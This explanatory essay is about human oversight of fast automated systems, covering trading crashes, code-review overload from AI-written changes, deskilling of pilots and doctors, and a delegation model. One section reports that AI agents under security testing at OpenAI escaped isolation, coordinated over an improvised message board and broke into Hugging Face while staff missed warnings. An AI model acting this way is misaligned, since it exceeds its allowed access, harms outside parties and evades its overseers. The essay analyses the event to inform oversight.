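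At 2:45 and 28 seconds, the futures exchange's automatic system paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. Individual shares did not yet recover. Many firms had set their trading systems to pause after large price movements so staff could assess the situation. With so many buyers absent, some shares sold for a penny. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of moments earlier.

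By about three o'clock most prices were back to normal, and after the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel those extreme trades. So criticism after the act was of some use. But the exchanges did not cancel trades at less extreme prices, and two years later Knight had to bear most of its losses.

### Why an operator needs enough different responses

Better information would have helped Knight's staff, but even an operator who knows exactly what is happening needs enough different ways to respond. W. Ross Ashby called this the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), and a small table is enough to derive it.

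Suppose a current pushes the seabed arm 0, 1, 2 or 3 centimetres to the right. The operator sees the push and can either do nothing or move the arm 2 centimetres to the left.

| Push from the current | Final position if the operator does nothing | Final position if the operator moves it 2 cm left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | On target | 2 cm left |
| 1 cm right | 1 cm right | 1 cm left |
| 2 cm right | 2 cm right | On target |
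| 3 cm right | 3 cm right | 1 cm right |

The operator does best by doing nothing about the two smaller pushes and moving the arm for the two larger ones. The arm then always ends up on target or 1 centimetre to the right. No strategy can bring it to the same position every time. The positions within each of the table's two columns are all different, so any one position appears at most twice in the table. A position can therefore be the result of at most two of the four pushes, so every strategy has at least two possible final positions.

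The same reasoning works for any numbers. If there are *D* disturbances and *R* responses, and different disturbances give different outcomes under any one response, then

number of outcomes ≥ D / R

With 64 disturbances and 8 responses, at least 8 outcomes remain. Engineers often measure variety in bits, where each bit doubles the number of possibilities. Since 64 is 2⁶ and 8 is 2³, the sum becomes a subtraction:

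6 bits of disturbance − 3 bits of response = at least 3 bits of outcome

The operator can't overcome this limit through skill, but can by changing the situation. If the operator clamps the arm to the wreck, all four pushes leave it in the same place, so the condition about different outcomes no longer holds. Similarly, an off switch is a single response that can deal with many disturbances, including some nobody has thought of, but using it also stops the machine from doing its job.

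Chin and colleagues treat a lack of reaction time as a lack of variety, which connects Ashby's law to Wiener's argument. A machine that takes 60 actions an hour, each of which can turn out in two ways that matter, produces 60 bits of variety an hour. An operator who chooses between two settings once an hour supplies one bit. If, with the setting held fixed, different patterns of actions always lead to different results, at least 59 bits remain outside the operator's control.

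### Controlling at a coarser level

Most people in charge of fast machines choose a broad goal, such as keeping the arm within 1 centimetre of the target, rather than trying to determine each action. In the table, two responses are enough to meet that goal every time. Under Ashby's law, an operator can narrow the range of outcomes only so far, but several different outcomes may be acceptable.

An operator who controls at this level needs less information and fewer responses, and can look after more machines, but gives up any say over what happens within the accepted range. This is harmless if differences within that range don't matter. The fund that sold the 75,000 contracts gave up control over the timing and price of each trade, and the price turned out to matter a great deal.

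Handing over the details also means that someone or something else must deal with them. An operator with 8 responses and a machine with 8 of its own can have up to 64 combinations, which may be enough to hold one outcome steady against 64 disturbances, but only if the machine uses its responses for the operator's purpose. Broad measures are slow to show when it doesn't. For example, a manager who follows the monthly number of software faults will not notice one new security hole among a thousand sound changes.

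### From planning to reacting

Erik Hollnagel's contextual control model, which he published in 1993, describes how people's decisions change as time runs short. It has four modes of control, which shade into one another. The reviewer of a proposed software change could work in any of them:

- **Strategic:** the reviewer considers whether the change suits the whole system and what it will make harder later.
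- **Tactical:** the reviewer follows a familiar procedure, such as a checklist.
- **Opportunistic:** the reviewer reacts to whatever stands out, such as an odd variable name.
- **Scrambled:** the reviewer approves or rejects changes almost at random.

The operator keeps up as long as

time to understand + time to choose + time to act ≤ time available

If the left side is larger, the situation has changed by the time the operator acts. How much time people believe they have also matters, as does whether their last action worked. A failed action adds to the operator's work and leaves less time to do it, so the operator can slide from one mode to the next. Knight's staff may have gone through something like this when they removed the newest software, which was the obvious possible cause. The model describes such behaviour but does not specify the number of minutes at which a reviewer stops planning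 and starts reacting.

A reviewer who has 480 minutes a day and receives 40 changes can spend 12 minutes on each. If the number rises to 60, the reviewer can spend 8 minutes on each, let 20 a day through unread, or keep to 12 minutes and fall behind by 20 a day. In that last case, 200 changes are waiting after ten working days, and a new one waits five days for review. By then colleagues or AI agents may have built further work on it, which makes a mistake harder to undo.

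Delays start before the reviewer is overloaded. If changes arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from submission to decision as

1 / (40 − a) working days

where *a* is the average number of changes that arrive each day and 40 is the number that the reviewer can handle. At 30 changes a day, the average is 48 minutes. At 39, it is a full working day, even though the reviewer can still, on average, keep up. A manager who sees that reviewers are busy nearly all the time may think the system is efficient, but the loop delay will then grow sharply with any small increase in work.

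### What happened when a company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged each month. The firm reached this target in the tenth month. By the end of the study, it labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI.

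| | Before | April 2026, or end of study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers who reviewed them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that received an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

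The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and their median size rose from 35 lines to 61. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

All three possibilities in the example occurred at the firm. Its reviewers approved more changes without comment, changes took longer to get through review, and more of them received no human review. If the shares and volumes refer to the same starting period, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests at the end as at the beginning, even though the share they reviewed fell. On the same assumption, the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11 per cent of the original volume to 32 per cent of a volume 3.1 times as large.

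He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly fell. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is the best available evidence against treating the lost human review as a disaster, since one would expect worse code to need more reversals and repairs. The evidence covers short periods, though, and would miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain. The firm also adopted AI eagerly and gave its developers unlimited use of the tools, so other companies may not see the same changes.

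Human review of code has declined unevenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no detectable AI involvement. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Rates were much lower for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Their review rate fell from about 50 per cent to below 30, or to about 40 in repositories that stayed active throughout. Much of the loss of review may therefore come from a small number of people who produce a great deal of code, and an organisation-wide average could hide this.

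### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that the company OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. OpenAI gives the following dates in its technical report of August 2026:

| Date | Event |
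|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff investigate and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Another alert leads staff to take a compromised internal server offline |
| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a different flaw |
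| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious internal activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face and begins to contain it |

OpenAI noticed the activity 11 days after the agents reached the internet and six days after the break-in ended. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

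There were too many messages for anyone to follow events by reading them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board in about five days. Some 700 of the agents joined the attack. At 30 seconds per item, one person would need 73 eight-hour days to read everything. The investigators had to rely on what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents" for much of their own analysis.

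This looks like the situation that Wiener described, but speed explains only part of it. OpenAI had warnings weeks before the breach but missed some and did not act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff who investigated the 27 June alert linked the activity to a security test and to the agents' message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand how important the message board was. These people had time to intervene but did not understand what the agents could do together, and a faster alert would not have given them that understanding.

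### Trading halts, rate limits and automated checkers

The best-known success of a trading halt is the five-second pause in May 2010. It broke the cycle of automatic selling and gave buyers a chance to come back. It did not work by returning control to people, because five seconds is too short for them to find out what is wrong. The firms that paused their own systems for longer, to give people time to think, made things worse for individual shares because so many of them left the market at once.

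Regulators then introduced automatic pauses for individual shares as well. On 24 August 2015, these paused trading nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to price investment funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 per cent fall. It closed the markets twice in its first week, and many observers thought investors had hurried to sell before the closures. The regulator suspended the rule within days.

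Halting works for machines that can stop safely without disrupting others that depend on them. A software company can usually stop its coding agents for an afternoon, but an aircraft has to keep flying. The people who order a halt also need to learn enough from it to restart safely. OpenAI stopped its tests in early July and closed the flaw it had found, but the agents found another flaw the day after the tests resumed.

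**Rate limits.** A limit on how much a machine can do in a given time keeps the damage small until people can respond. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to any automatic control. In 45 minutes, the firm built up positions worth about $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million per second. An automatic limit would have stopped the trading within about a second, before anyone understood the fault.

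The equivalent for the reviewer is a limit of 40 changes a day, which preserves the 12 minutes for each. Of the three remedies, only this one directly protects the reviewer's time, but the company gives up a third of its potential output. Competition will tempt the company to raise the limit. Developers could stay within it by submitting larger changes, so it should apply to the amount of code as well. A limit on quantity also does not prevent a single action that causes great harm, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

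An automated checker can keep up with the program it checks, but it must be allowed to block actions. An automatic system sent Knight's 97 emails, and they changed nothing because a person still had to read them.

How much a checker adds also depends on whether it misses the same errors as the human reviewer. Suppose the checker catches 80 per cent of errors and the reviewer catches 50 per cent. If the errors they miss are unrelated, only 10 per cent get past both. If the reviewer catches only errors that the checker has also caught, 20 per cent get through and the human review adds nothing. A checker built on the same AI model as the program that writes the code may overlook the errors that the model tends to make. The flat reversal rate in the study by He and colleagues is encouraging, but it can't show how many errors both the automated and human reviewers missed.

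He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. In the earlier example, a checker might clear 45 of the 60 daily changes, leaving the reviewer 32 minutes for each of the other 15. If the reviewer also read five of the cleared changes, chosen at random, there would be 24 minutes for each of the 20. If 1 per cent of the cleared changes contained a serious error, a reviewer who caught every such error in the sample would find about one a month, so the company would learn only slowly how far it could trust the checker.

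## How people lose the skills they need to take over

A reviewer who leaves most changes to an automated checker reads much less code. Over time this could lead to deskilling, the loss of a person's ability to do a task because a machine now does it. The loss may go unnoticed until the machine stops and the person has to take over.

### What an operator needs in order to take over

Taking over requires motor skill, diagnostic skill and current knowledge of the situation, and each of them fades in a different way.

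Motor skill covers how far to move a control and when. Bainbridge described how experienced process operators bring a plant to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and swing around the target. Without practice, an experienced operator's skill deteriorates. Operators then have to wait to see what each action does before taking the next, which lengthens the delay in the control loop. If the plant responds oddly, they can't easily tell whether it has a fault or they have misjudged the control.

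Diagnostic skill is the ability to work out what has gone wrong and what to do about it. It depends on long-term knowledge of how the process behaves, which is harder to recall when people rarely use it. Bainbridge added that people build this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, so she worried that later operators would lack the skills of those who had once run the plants by hand.

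Current knowledge is an operator's picture of the present situation. Operators of manual plants come in to work early to build it up. Even skilled operators lose it within minutes after they stop following the process, so practice does little to protect it.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and without reliable speed readings.

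The false readings lasted only about a minute. If the crew had kept the nose and engine power roughly where they were, the aircraft would have continued safely. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up while struggling to stop the aircraft rolling from side to side. It climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning the wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilot mostly kept pulling back. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

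The crew lacked all three things they needed. At high altitude an aircraft reacts strongly to small stick movements, and the false readings had switched the flight-control software to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The co-pilots noticed that they had lost the speed readings but did not carry out the procedure for it, and according to the BEA the crew never formally identified the stall. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling and the instrument readings were hard to reconcile.

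The BEA found that neither co-pilot had training in manual handling at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They may never have had the skills they needed, though people often cite the accident as proof that automation erodes flying skill. The design of the stall warning also misled them. It stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the data, although the aircraft was still stalled, and it started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise and continued safely.

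### What experienced pilots could still do by hand

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reported how 16 airline pilots coped with a similar failure, among other tasks. The pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience, flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator while the researchers switched off different parts of the automation.

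Their motor skills had lasted fairly well. They made few serious errors on the arrival and approach when they flew by hand, even without the flight director's guidance bars. They had more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight computer:

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Fly to a radio beacon | 1 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
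| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 |

Most of the pilots could operate the old radio equipment, but they made mistakes keeping track of where they were and what came next. Only one pilot finished the whole exercise without such a mistake.

The researchers then made every airspeed indicator in the cockpit show a false speed. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 15 still followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. Fourteen correctly responded by lowering the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the warning between 4 and 13 times.

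About every two minutes during the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered from the flight more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their diagnostic skills if they mentally follow what the automation does. It may also be that less capable pilots daydream more.

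The study can't show how much skill these pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them before they began to use automation and there was no comparison group. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment that did measure loss. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. They still handled the controls well but had become significantly worse at the cognitive part, such as remembering procedures. However, these trainees had not flown at all during the gap, whereas an airline pilot watches the automation perform these tasks on every flight.

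### Doctors who look for polyps with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they performed without it in the three months after.

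The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The difference is 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But the study was observational, and other things also changed. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and carried out nearly twice as many examinations as before. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex but had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The doctors found advanced adenomas, which matter most for cancer, at practically the same rate per examination in both periods.

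With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, still below the 28.4 per cent from before they had it. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been looking less carefully even with the AI's help.

The doctors had an average of more than 27 years' experience, so losing a skill in three months would be surprising. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that the results surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on the AI. If the doctors had come to expect help and searched less thoroughly without it, they might recover quickly once the AI was gone.

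A Norwegian trial measured what happens after the AI is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. The figures show how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
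| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first period to the last in either group. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but the trial detected no lasting gain or loss in their skill. It could have missed a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 per cent.

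The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right if doctors search less carefully while AI is part of their routine and recover when it is not. Pedersen and colleagues consider this explanation. They also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after AI was introduced, although three more years of experience may have hidden some loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, so the evidence for lasting deskilling among doctors is still weak.

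### People who never learn the skill

There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. Bastani and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in 2025, with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost, the students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions and were split into three groups. One practised with textbooks and notes, one with a chat program based on GPT-4, and one with a version called GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, which is published by the researchers' university.

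The students with the ordinary chat program did better in practice, but when they later worked without it, their grades were 17 per cent lower than those of students who had never had it. GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm. The trial covered one school and a few topics, and it measured how well students learned new material, so it provides little evidence about how fast experts forget.

Programmers learning something new show a similar effect. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who could not. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill they would need to check an AI's code. The quiz came soon after the tasks, so the study didn't measure whether the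 gap lasted.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the final stage than those who didn't. This doesn't show that asking for help caused the difference, because people who find puzzles hard may ask for more help.

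*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those who appeared on the rosters of two elite contests. Among newer users who had reached the university contest, those whose records had shown a larger increase in these signs performed better when working without AI. Perhaps strong programmers use AI to practise more, while others use it to avoid practising. But the strong programmers had already passed a selection process, and nobody directly observed how users worked with AI.

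Nobody yet knows how much skill people are losing by using AI at work. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), this is because experiments can test what people have learned, but only on a small scale, and companies' usage records cover millions of people but don't show what they can do without AI.

### A model of skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to turn such findings into a general theory. They describe how a person's capability *H* changes with delegation *D*, the share of a task handed to the machine. Both run from 0 to 1:

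dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The left side is the speed at which capability changes. The first term on the right is learning, and the second is forgetting:

- α is the rate of learning. People learn only from the work they still do themselves, which is 1 − D. They learn faster if they already know something, and more slowly as they approach full skill.
- β is the rate of forgetting, which rises with delegation.
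- ε is a small number, 0.01, that allows someone with no skill at all to start learning.

Suppose delegation stays fixed. Capability settles where learning balances forgetting. Leaving out ε, this means

αH(1 − H)(1 − D) = βHD

Dividing both sides by H and rearranging gives the level at which capability settles:

H* = 1 − βD / [α(1 − D)]

The middle column below uses a learning rate of 0.10 and a forgetting rate of 0.02. The last column uses the rates from Park and colleagues' simulations.

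| Share delegated | H* with α = 0.10, β = 0.02 | H* with α = 0.05, β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| One-half | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Four-fifths | 0.20 | almost none |
| More than five-sixths | almost none | almost none |

In the middle column, raising delegation from one-fifth to one-half lowers skill by 0.15 of its full level, and raising it from one-half to four-fifths lowers skill by another 0.60. The second drop is larger because the loss depends on D/(1 − D), the ratio of the work people hand over to the work they still do, which rises from 1 at half delegation to 4 at four-fifths. Skill falls to zero when D reaches α/(α + β), which is five-sixths in the middle column but only five-eighths in the last one. The safe level of delegation therefore depends heavily on the rates α and β, which nobody has measured well.

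A second equation describes how delegation changes:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

*K* is the machine's capability on the same scale as *H*, and D̄ is the average delegation among other people. People delegate more when the machine is better than they are, at a rate set by γ, and when others delegate, at a rate set by δ. Delegating lowers their skill, which widens the gap between them and the machine and gives them a reason to delegate still more. Park and colleagues call this the enrichment paradox, because improving the machine can destroy the skill of the people who work with it.

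### How well the model's claims hold up

Park and colleagues' best-known claim is that human skill collapses once the machine's capability (K) passes about 0.85. This threshold comes from a simulation of 100 people with random variation. Average skill stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90.

The equations themselves contain no such threshold. A fully skilled person outperforms any machine with K below 1 and has no reason to delegate to it, so full skill with no delegation is stable whenever K is below 1. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, which pushes some individuals into dependence early.

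The starting point may matter just as much. The simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their work. Park and colleagues set both γ and δ to 0.5, and if everyone delegates equally, the second equation makes delegation rise whenever

H < K + D

With K at 0.85 and D at 0.10, a person's skill (H) would have to exceed 0.95 to stop delegation from rising. But under the first equation, skill can reach only about 0.93 at that level of delegation, so delegation keeps rising from the start, even without noise. This calculation leaves out the simulation's occasional AI failures and its setting for the range of tasks AI can do, which does not appear in the published equations. Since H can't exceed 1, the same inequality means that any delegation above 1 − K will keep growing, a threshold of 5 per cent when K is 0.95. A regulator could not rely on one critical value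 of K, because the danger also depends on how much people already delegate and how strongly they copy each other.

In the model, people also delegate to very poor machines. Someone who has lost all skill will keep delegating to a machine with a capability of 0.1, because their own is zero. In practice, people might abandon such a machine or hire someone who can do the work.

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate in four domains: school mathematics, colonoscopy, navigation and flying. They had only one measured decline for each, so they could always choose a rate that fit perfectly. The formula they used also describes simple exponential forgetting and leaves out learning, so the fits are no evidence for the rest of the model. For flying, they treated a 38 per cent failure rate as a 38 per cent loss of skill over 20 years. They attribute the figure to another paper by Casner, but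 it matches the 6 out of 16 pilots who missed a heading in the 2014 study. That study did not measure the pilots' earlier skill.

A broader test fits the model to mathematics scores from PISA, the international school tests, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation, but the test uses internet adoption, not AI use, as its measure of delegation. The last PISA tests took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The fit uses only the model's first equation, so it can't test the threshold.

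The comparison with rival models is doubtful even as a test of the first equation. Park and colleagues use a score called BIC, which includes a penalty for each estimated number in a model. Their model scores 521 and an exponential curve scores 547, where lower is better. They count 3 estimated numbers for their own model and 16 for the curve, 15 of which are separate starting levels for the countries. Their model also needs a starting level for each country, and counting those would add about 69 points to its score and reverse the ranking.

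Their own equation also weakens their claim that lost skill is practically irreversible. They say that someone who has lost all their skill would need about 2,000 units of time to regain half of it after the AI is gone. Solving the equation with their values gives about 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Losing 99 per cent of a skill under full delegation takes about 153 units, so in this model people recover at least as fast as they decline.

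Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis that needs testing in long-term studies. The first equation is still useful because it shows that, if people learn by doing and forget without practice, delegating another tenth of their work can make them lose far more skill when they already delegate most of it.

### Which skills people can afford to lose

People have abandoned many skills without much harm. Most adults can no longer extract a square root by hand, but they manage well because calculators are cheap, reliable and easy to replace. Park and colleagues accept this example and attribute the lack of harm to the narrow range of tasks that a calculator takes over.

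A stronger reply to worries about deskilling is that people can use the time they save to learn something more valuable. Park and colleagues tested this by adding a second skill to their model. When people put all the time they saved on one skill into the other, their average skill rose slightly above its starting level. The gain disappeared once the machine was good at both. This result depends on the assumption that people delegate whatever a machine does better, but people also keep up skills for other reasons, as chess players do.

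How much it matters that an operator has lost a skill depends on what happens when the machine fails. A colonoscopy clinic can usually postpone an examination if its AI breaks down, but a crew in mid-flight has to keep flying. Motor skill is therefore essential where the machine can hand over control within seconds and the process can't safely stop. If the process can safely stop, the operator may only need to know when to stop it.

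Diagnostic skill is harder to give up, because operators need it to notice when to take over. Someone who uses a calculator doesn't need long multiplication but should see that 48 × 52 can't be 25,000. A pilot may never need to tune a radio beacon again but must still notice a descent towards high ground. Programmers can forget a language's exact commands if they can still follow what a program does and find out why it fails. Operators also need some practice at the task to judge which results are plausible, which limits how much of it they can hand over.

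### Manual practice, simulators and withheld answers

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. In Park and colleagues' simulation, with K at 0.90, reserving a fifth of the work for people raised their skill from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues emphasise this 92 per cent increase, but 0.305 is still less than a third of full skill. Reserving two-fifths raised it to 0.528. These figures are subject to all the model's uncertainties, and the model treats every hour of practice as equally useful.

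Casner and colleagues' results suggest that the kind of practice matters a lot. Eleven of their 16 pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but only two of those who answered also switched off the flight director, and none practised navigating without the flight computer. When the choice was theirs, the pilots mostly practised the skill that lasts longest. A rule that requires only hours of manual flying could have the same result. Park and colleagues cite two safety alerts from the US Federal Aviation Administration as a precedent for compulsory practice, but the alerts only recommend more manual flying.

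Practising on real work can also harm the people it serves. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic switched the AI off for 200 of every 1,000 patients, it might miss adenomas in about 16 more of them. The true number may be lower, because they suspect that doctors in such trials did worse than usual when they worked without AI.

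Simulators avoid this drawback and can reproduce emergencies that nobody would create on purpose. They are also the only practical place to practise some skills, such as flying by hand at the altitudes where Air France 447 got into trouble, because airlines normally have to use the autopilot there. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach how a process generally behaves, but learning to react quickly required a realistic one. Operators who must recognise a fault from how readings change need to practise on moving displays, not still pictures.

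The main weakness of simulators is that trainers can include only faults they have thought of. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instruments at their airlines did no better than the others, and the researchers suspected that the airlines kept repeating a few familiar failures. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems, and she found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. Varying the failures and not announcing them would probably make simulator sessions more useful, but would also make pilots harder to grade by a standard checklist.

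Tutoring designs that withhold answers have the best experimental support, but the evidence comes from students. GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm to learning, probably because students still had to work out the solutions. A professional with a deadline has less patience for hints and can often switch to another program that gives the answer. It would be more practical to have experts record their own judgement before they see the machine's. A doctor could examine a section of bowel first and then turn on the AI's markings. This would keep the doctor in practice and show how often the AI found something the doctor had missed, but each examination would take longer.

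## How people and learning machines change each other

When a machine learns from its user, both adapt. With the T-38 and the YF-22, only the pilots adapted, because the aircraft did not learn from them. Even if a doctor records a judgement before seeing a machine's answer, that answer may still affect how the doctor judges the next patient. If the manufacturer trains the machine's next version on doctors' decisions, the machine will change too.

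A company may train a new version of its system on the combined choices and approvals of many users. A chatbot also responds to its context, the conversation so far, so one remark can change the next reply without any training. In both cases, the output influences what the user does next, which becomes new training data or context.

The user's goals may change as well, which complicates Chin and colleagues' definition of control as the ability to set and reliably achieve attainable goals. A viewer whose tastes have moved towards whatever a video service supplies will reliably get what they want, and so still has control by this definition. To call this a loss of control, one has to decide whether to count the viewer's earlier goals, their present ones, or those they would endorse on reflection. A change of goals isn't a loss of control by itself, since people also change their goals for good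 reasons, for example after talking to a teacher.

### Recommender systems

*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) defines coevolution as a process in which people and AI algorithms continuously influence each other. Its main example is the recommender system, which suggests videos, products, routes or contacts. The system is trained on users' choices, and its suggestions then influence their later choices, which become new training data.

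Librarians and television advertisements influenced people's choices before recommenders did. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that recommenders differ from them in five ways, all matters of degree. Recommenders are present on almost every online platform, their suggestions are persuasive because they are personalized, and they record both what they suggest and how people respond. Companies can also retrain them quickly with little human oversight, and the many interactions between users and products make the whole system very complex.

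The loop makes success hard to judge. If viewers click on a growing share of a service's suggestions, that alone doesn't show whether the service has become better at predicting their tastes or their tastes have moved towards its suggestions. In a theoretical study by Jiang and colleagues, which Pedreschi and colleagues describe, a perfectly accurate recommender made users' interests degenerate quickly. Adding randomness to users' choices and enlarging the pool of items slowed the process.

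A simulation of police patrols by Ensign and colleagues shows how a system can produce data that seem to confirm its predictions. A program sends officers to the districts where it predicts the most crime. They find crimes there partly because they are looking, and their reports go back into the program. Districts with few officers produce few reports whether or not they have much crime. The simulated distribution of crime eventually stopped resembling the historical records. The researchers found a correction that makes the program less likely to send officers back as their discoveries enter the data.

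People may also adapt deliberately. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) note in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that people classified by an algorithm can change their features, which may force the algorithm's owner to retrain it. For example, a loan applicant might close an unused account only because the scoring system penalises it.

Most studies measure only one direction of the influence. In an experiment on Twitter, some users saw posts in time order and others saw a personalised selection, which substantially amplified political messages. The experiment measured how the recommender affected what people saw, but not how their reactions then changed the recommender. Pedreschi and colleagues note that researchers rarely know which suggestions came before a choice or how often a platform retrains its system. They want data that track suggestions, reactions and retraining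 through each round, but platforms own most of these data and seldom publish them.

### How a small bias could grow

A simple model shows when such a loop makes a bias worse. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a person's judgement leans in one direction by an amount *b*, and a machine that has learned from the person leans *k* times as far. The person then moves a share *a* of the way towards the machine's view:

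(1 − a)b + akb = b[1 + a(k − 1)]

Outside evidence, such as a friend's opinion or a measurement, removes a share *r* of the original bias. Each round therefore multiplies the bias by

1 + a(k − 1) − r

If the person moves 30 per cent of the way towards the machine's output each round (*a* = 0.3) and the machine amplifies the person's bias by a fifth (*k* = 1.2), then without outside evidence the bias grows by 6 per cent a round and doubles in about 12 rounds.

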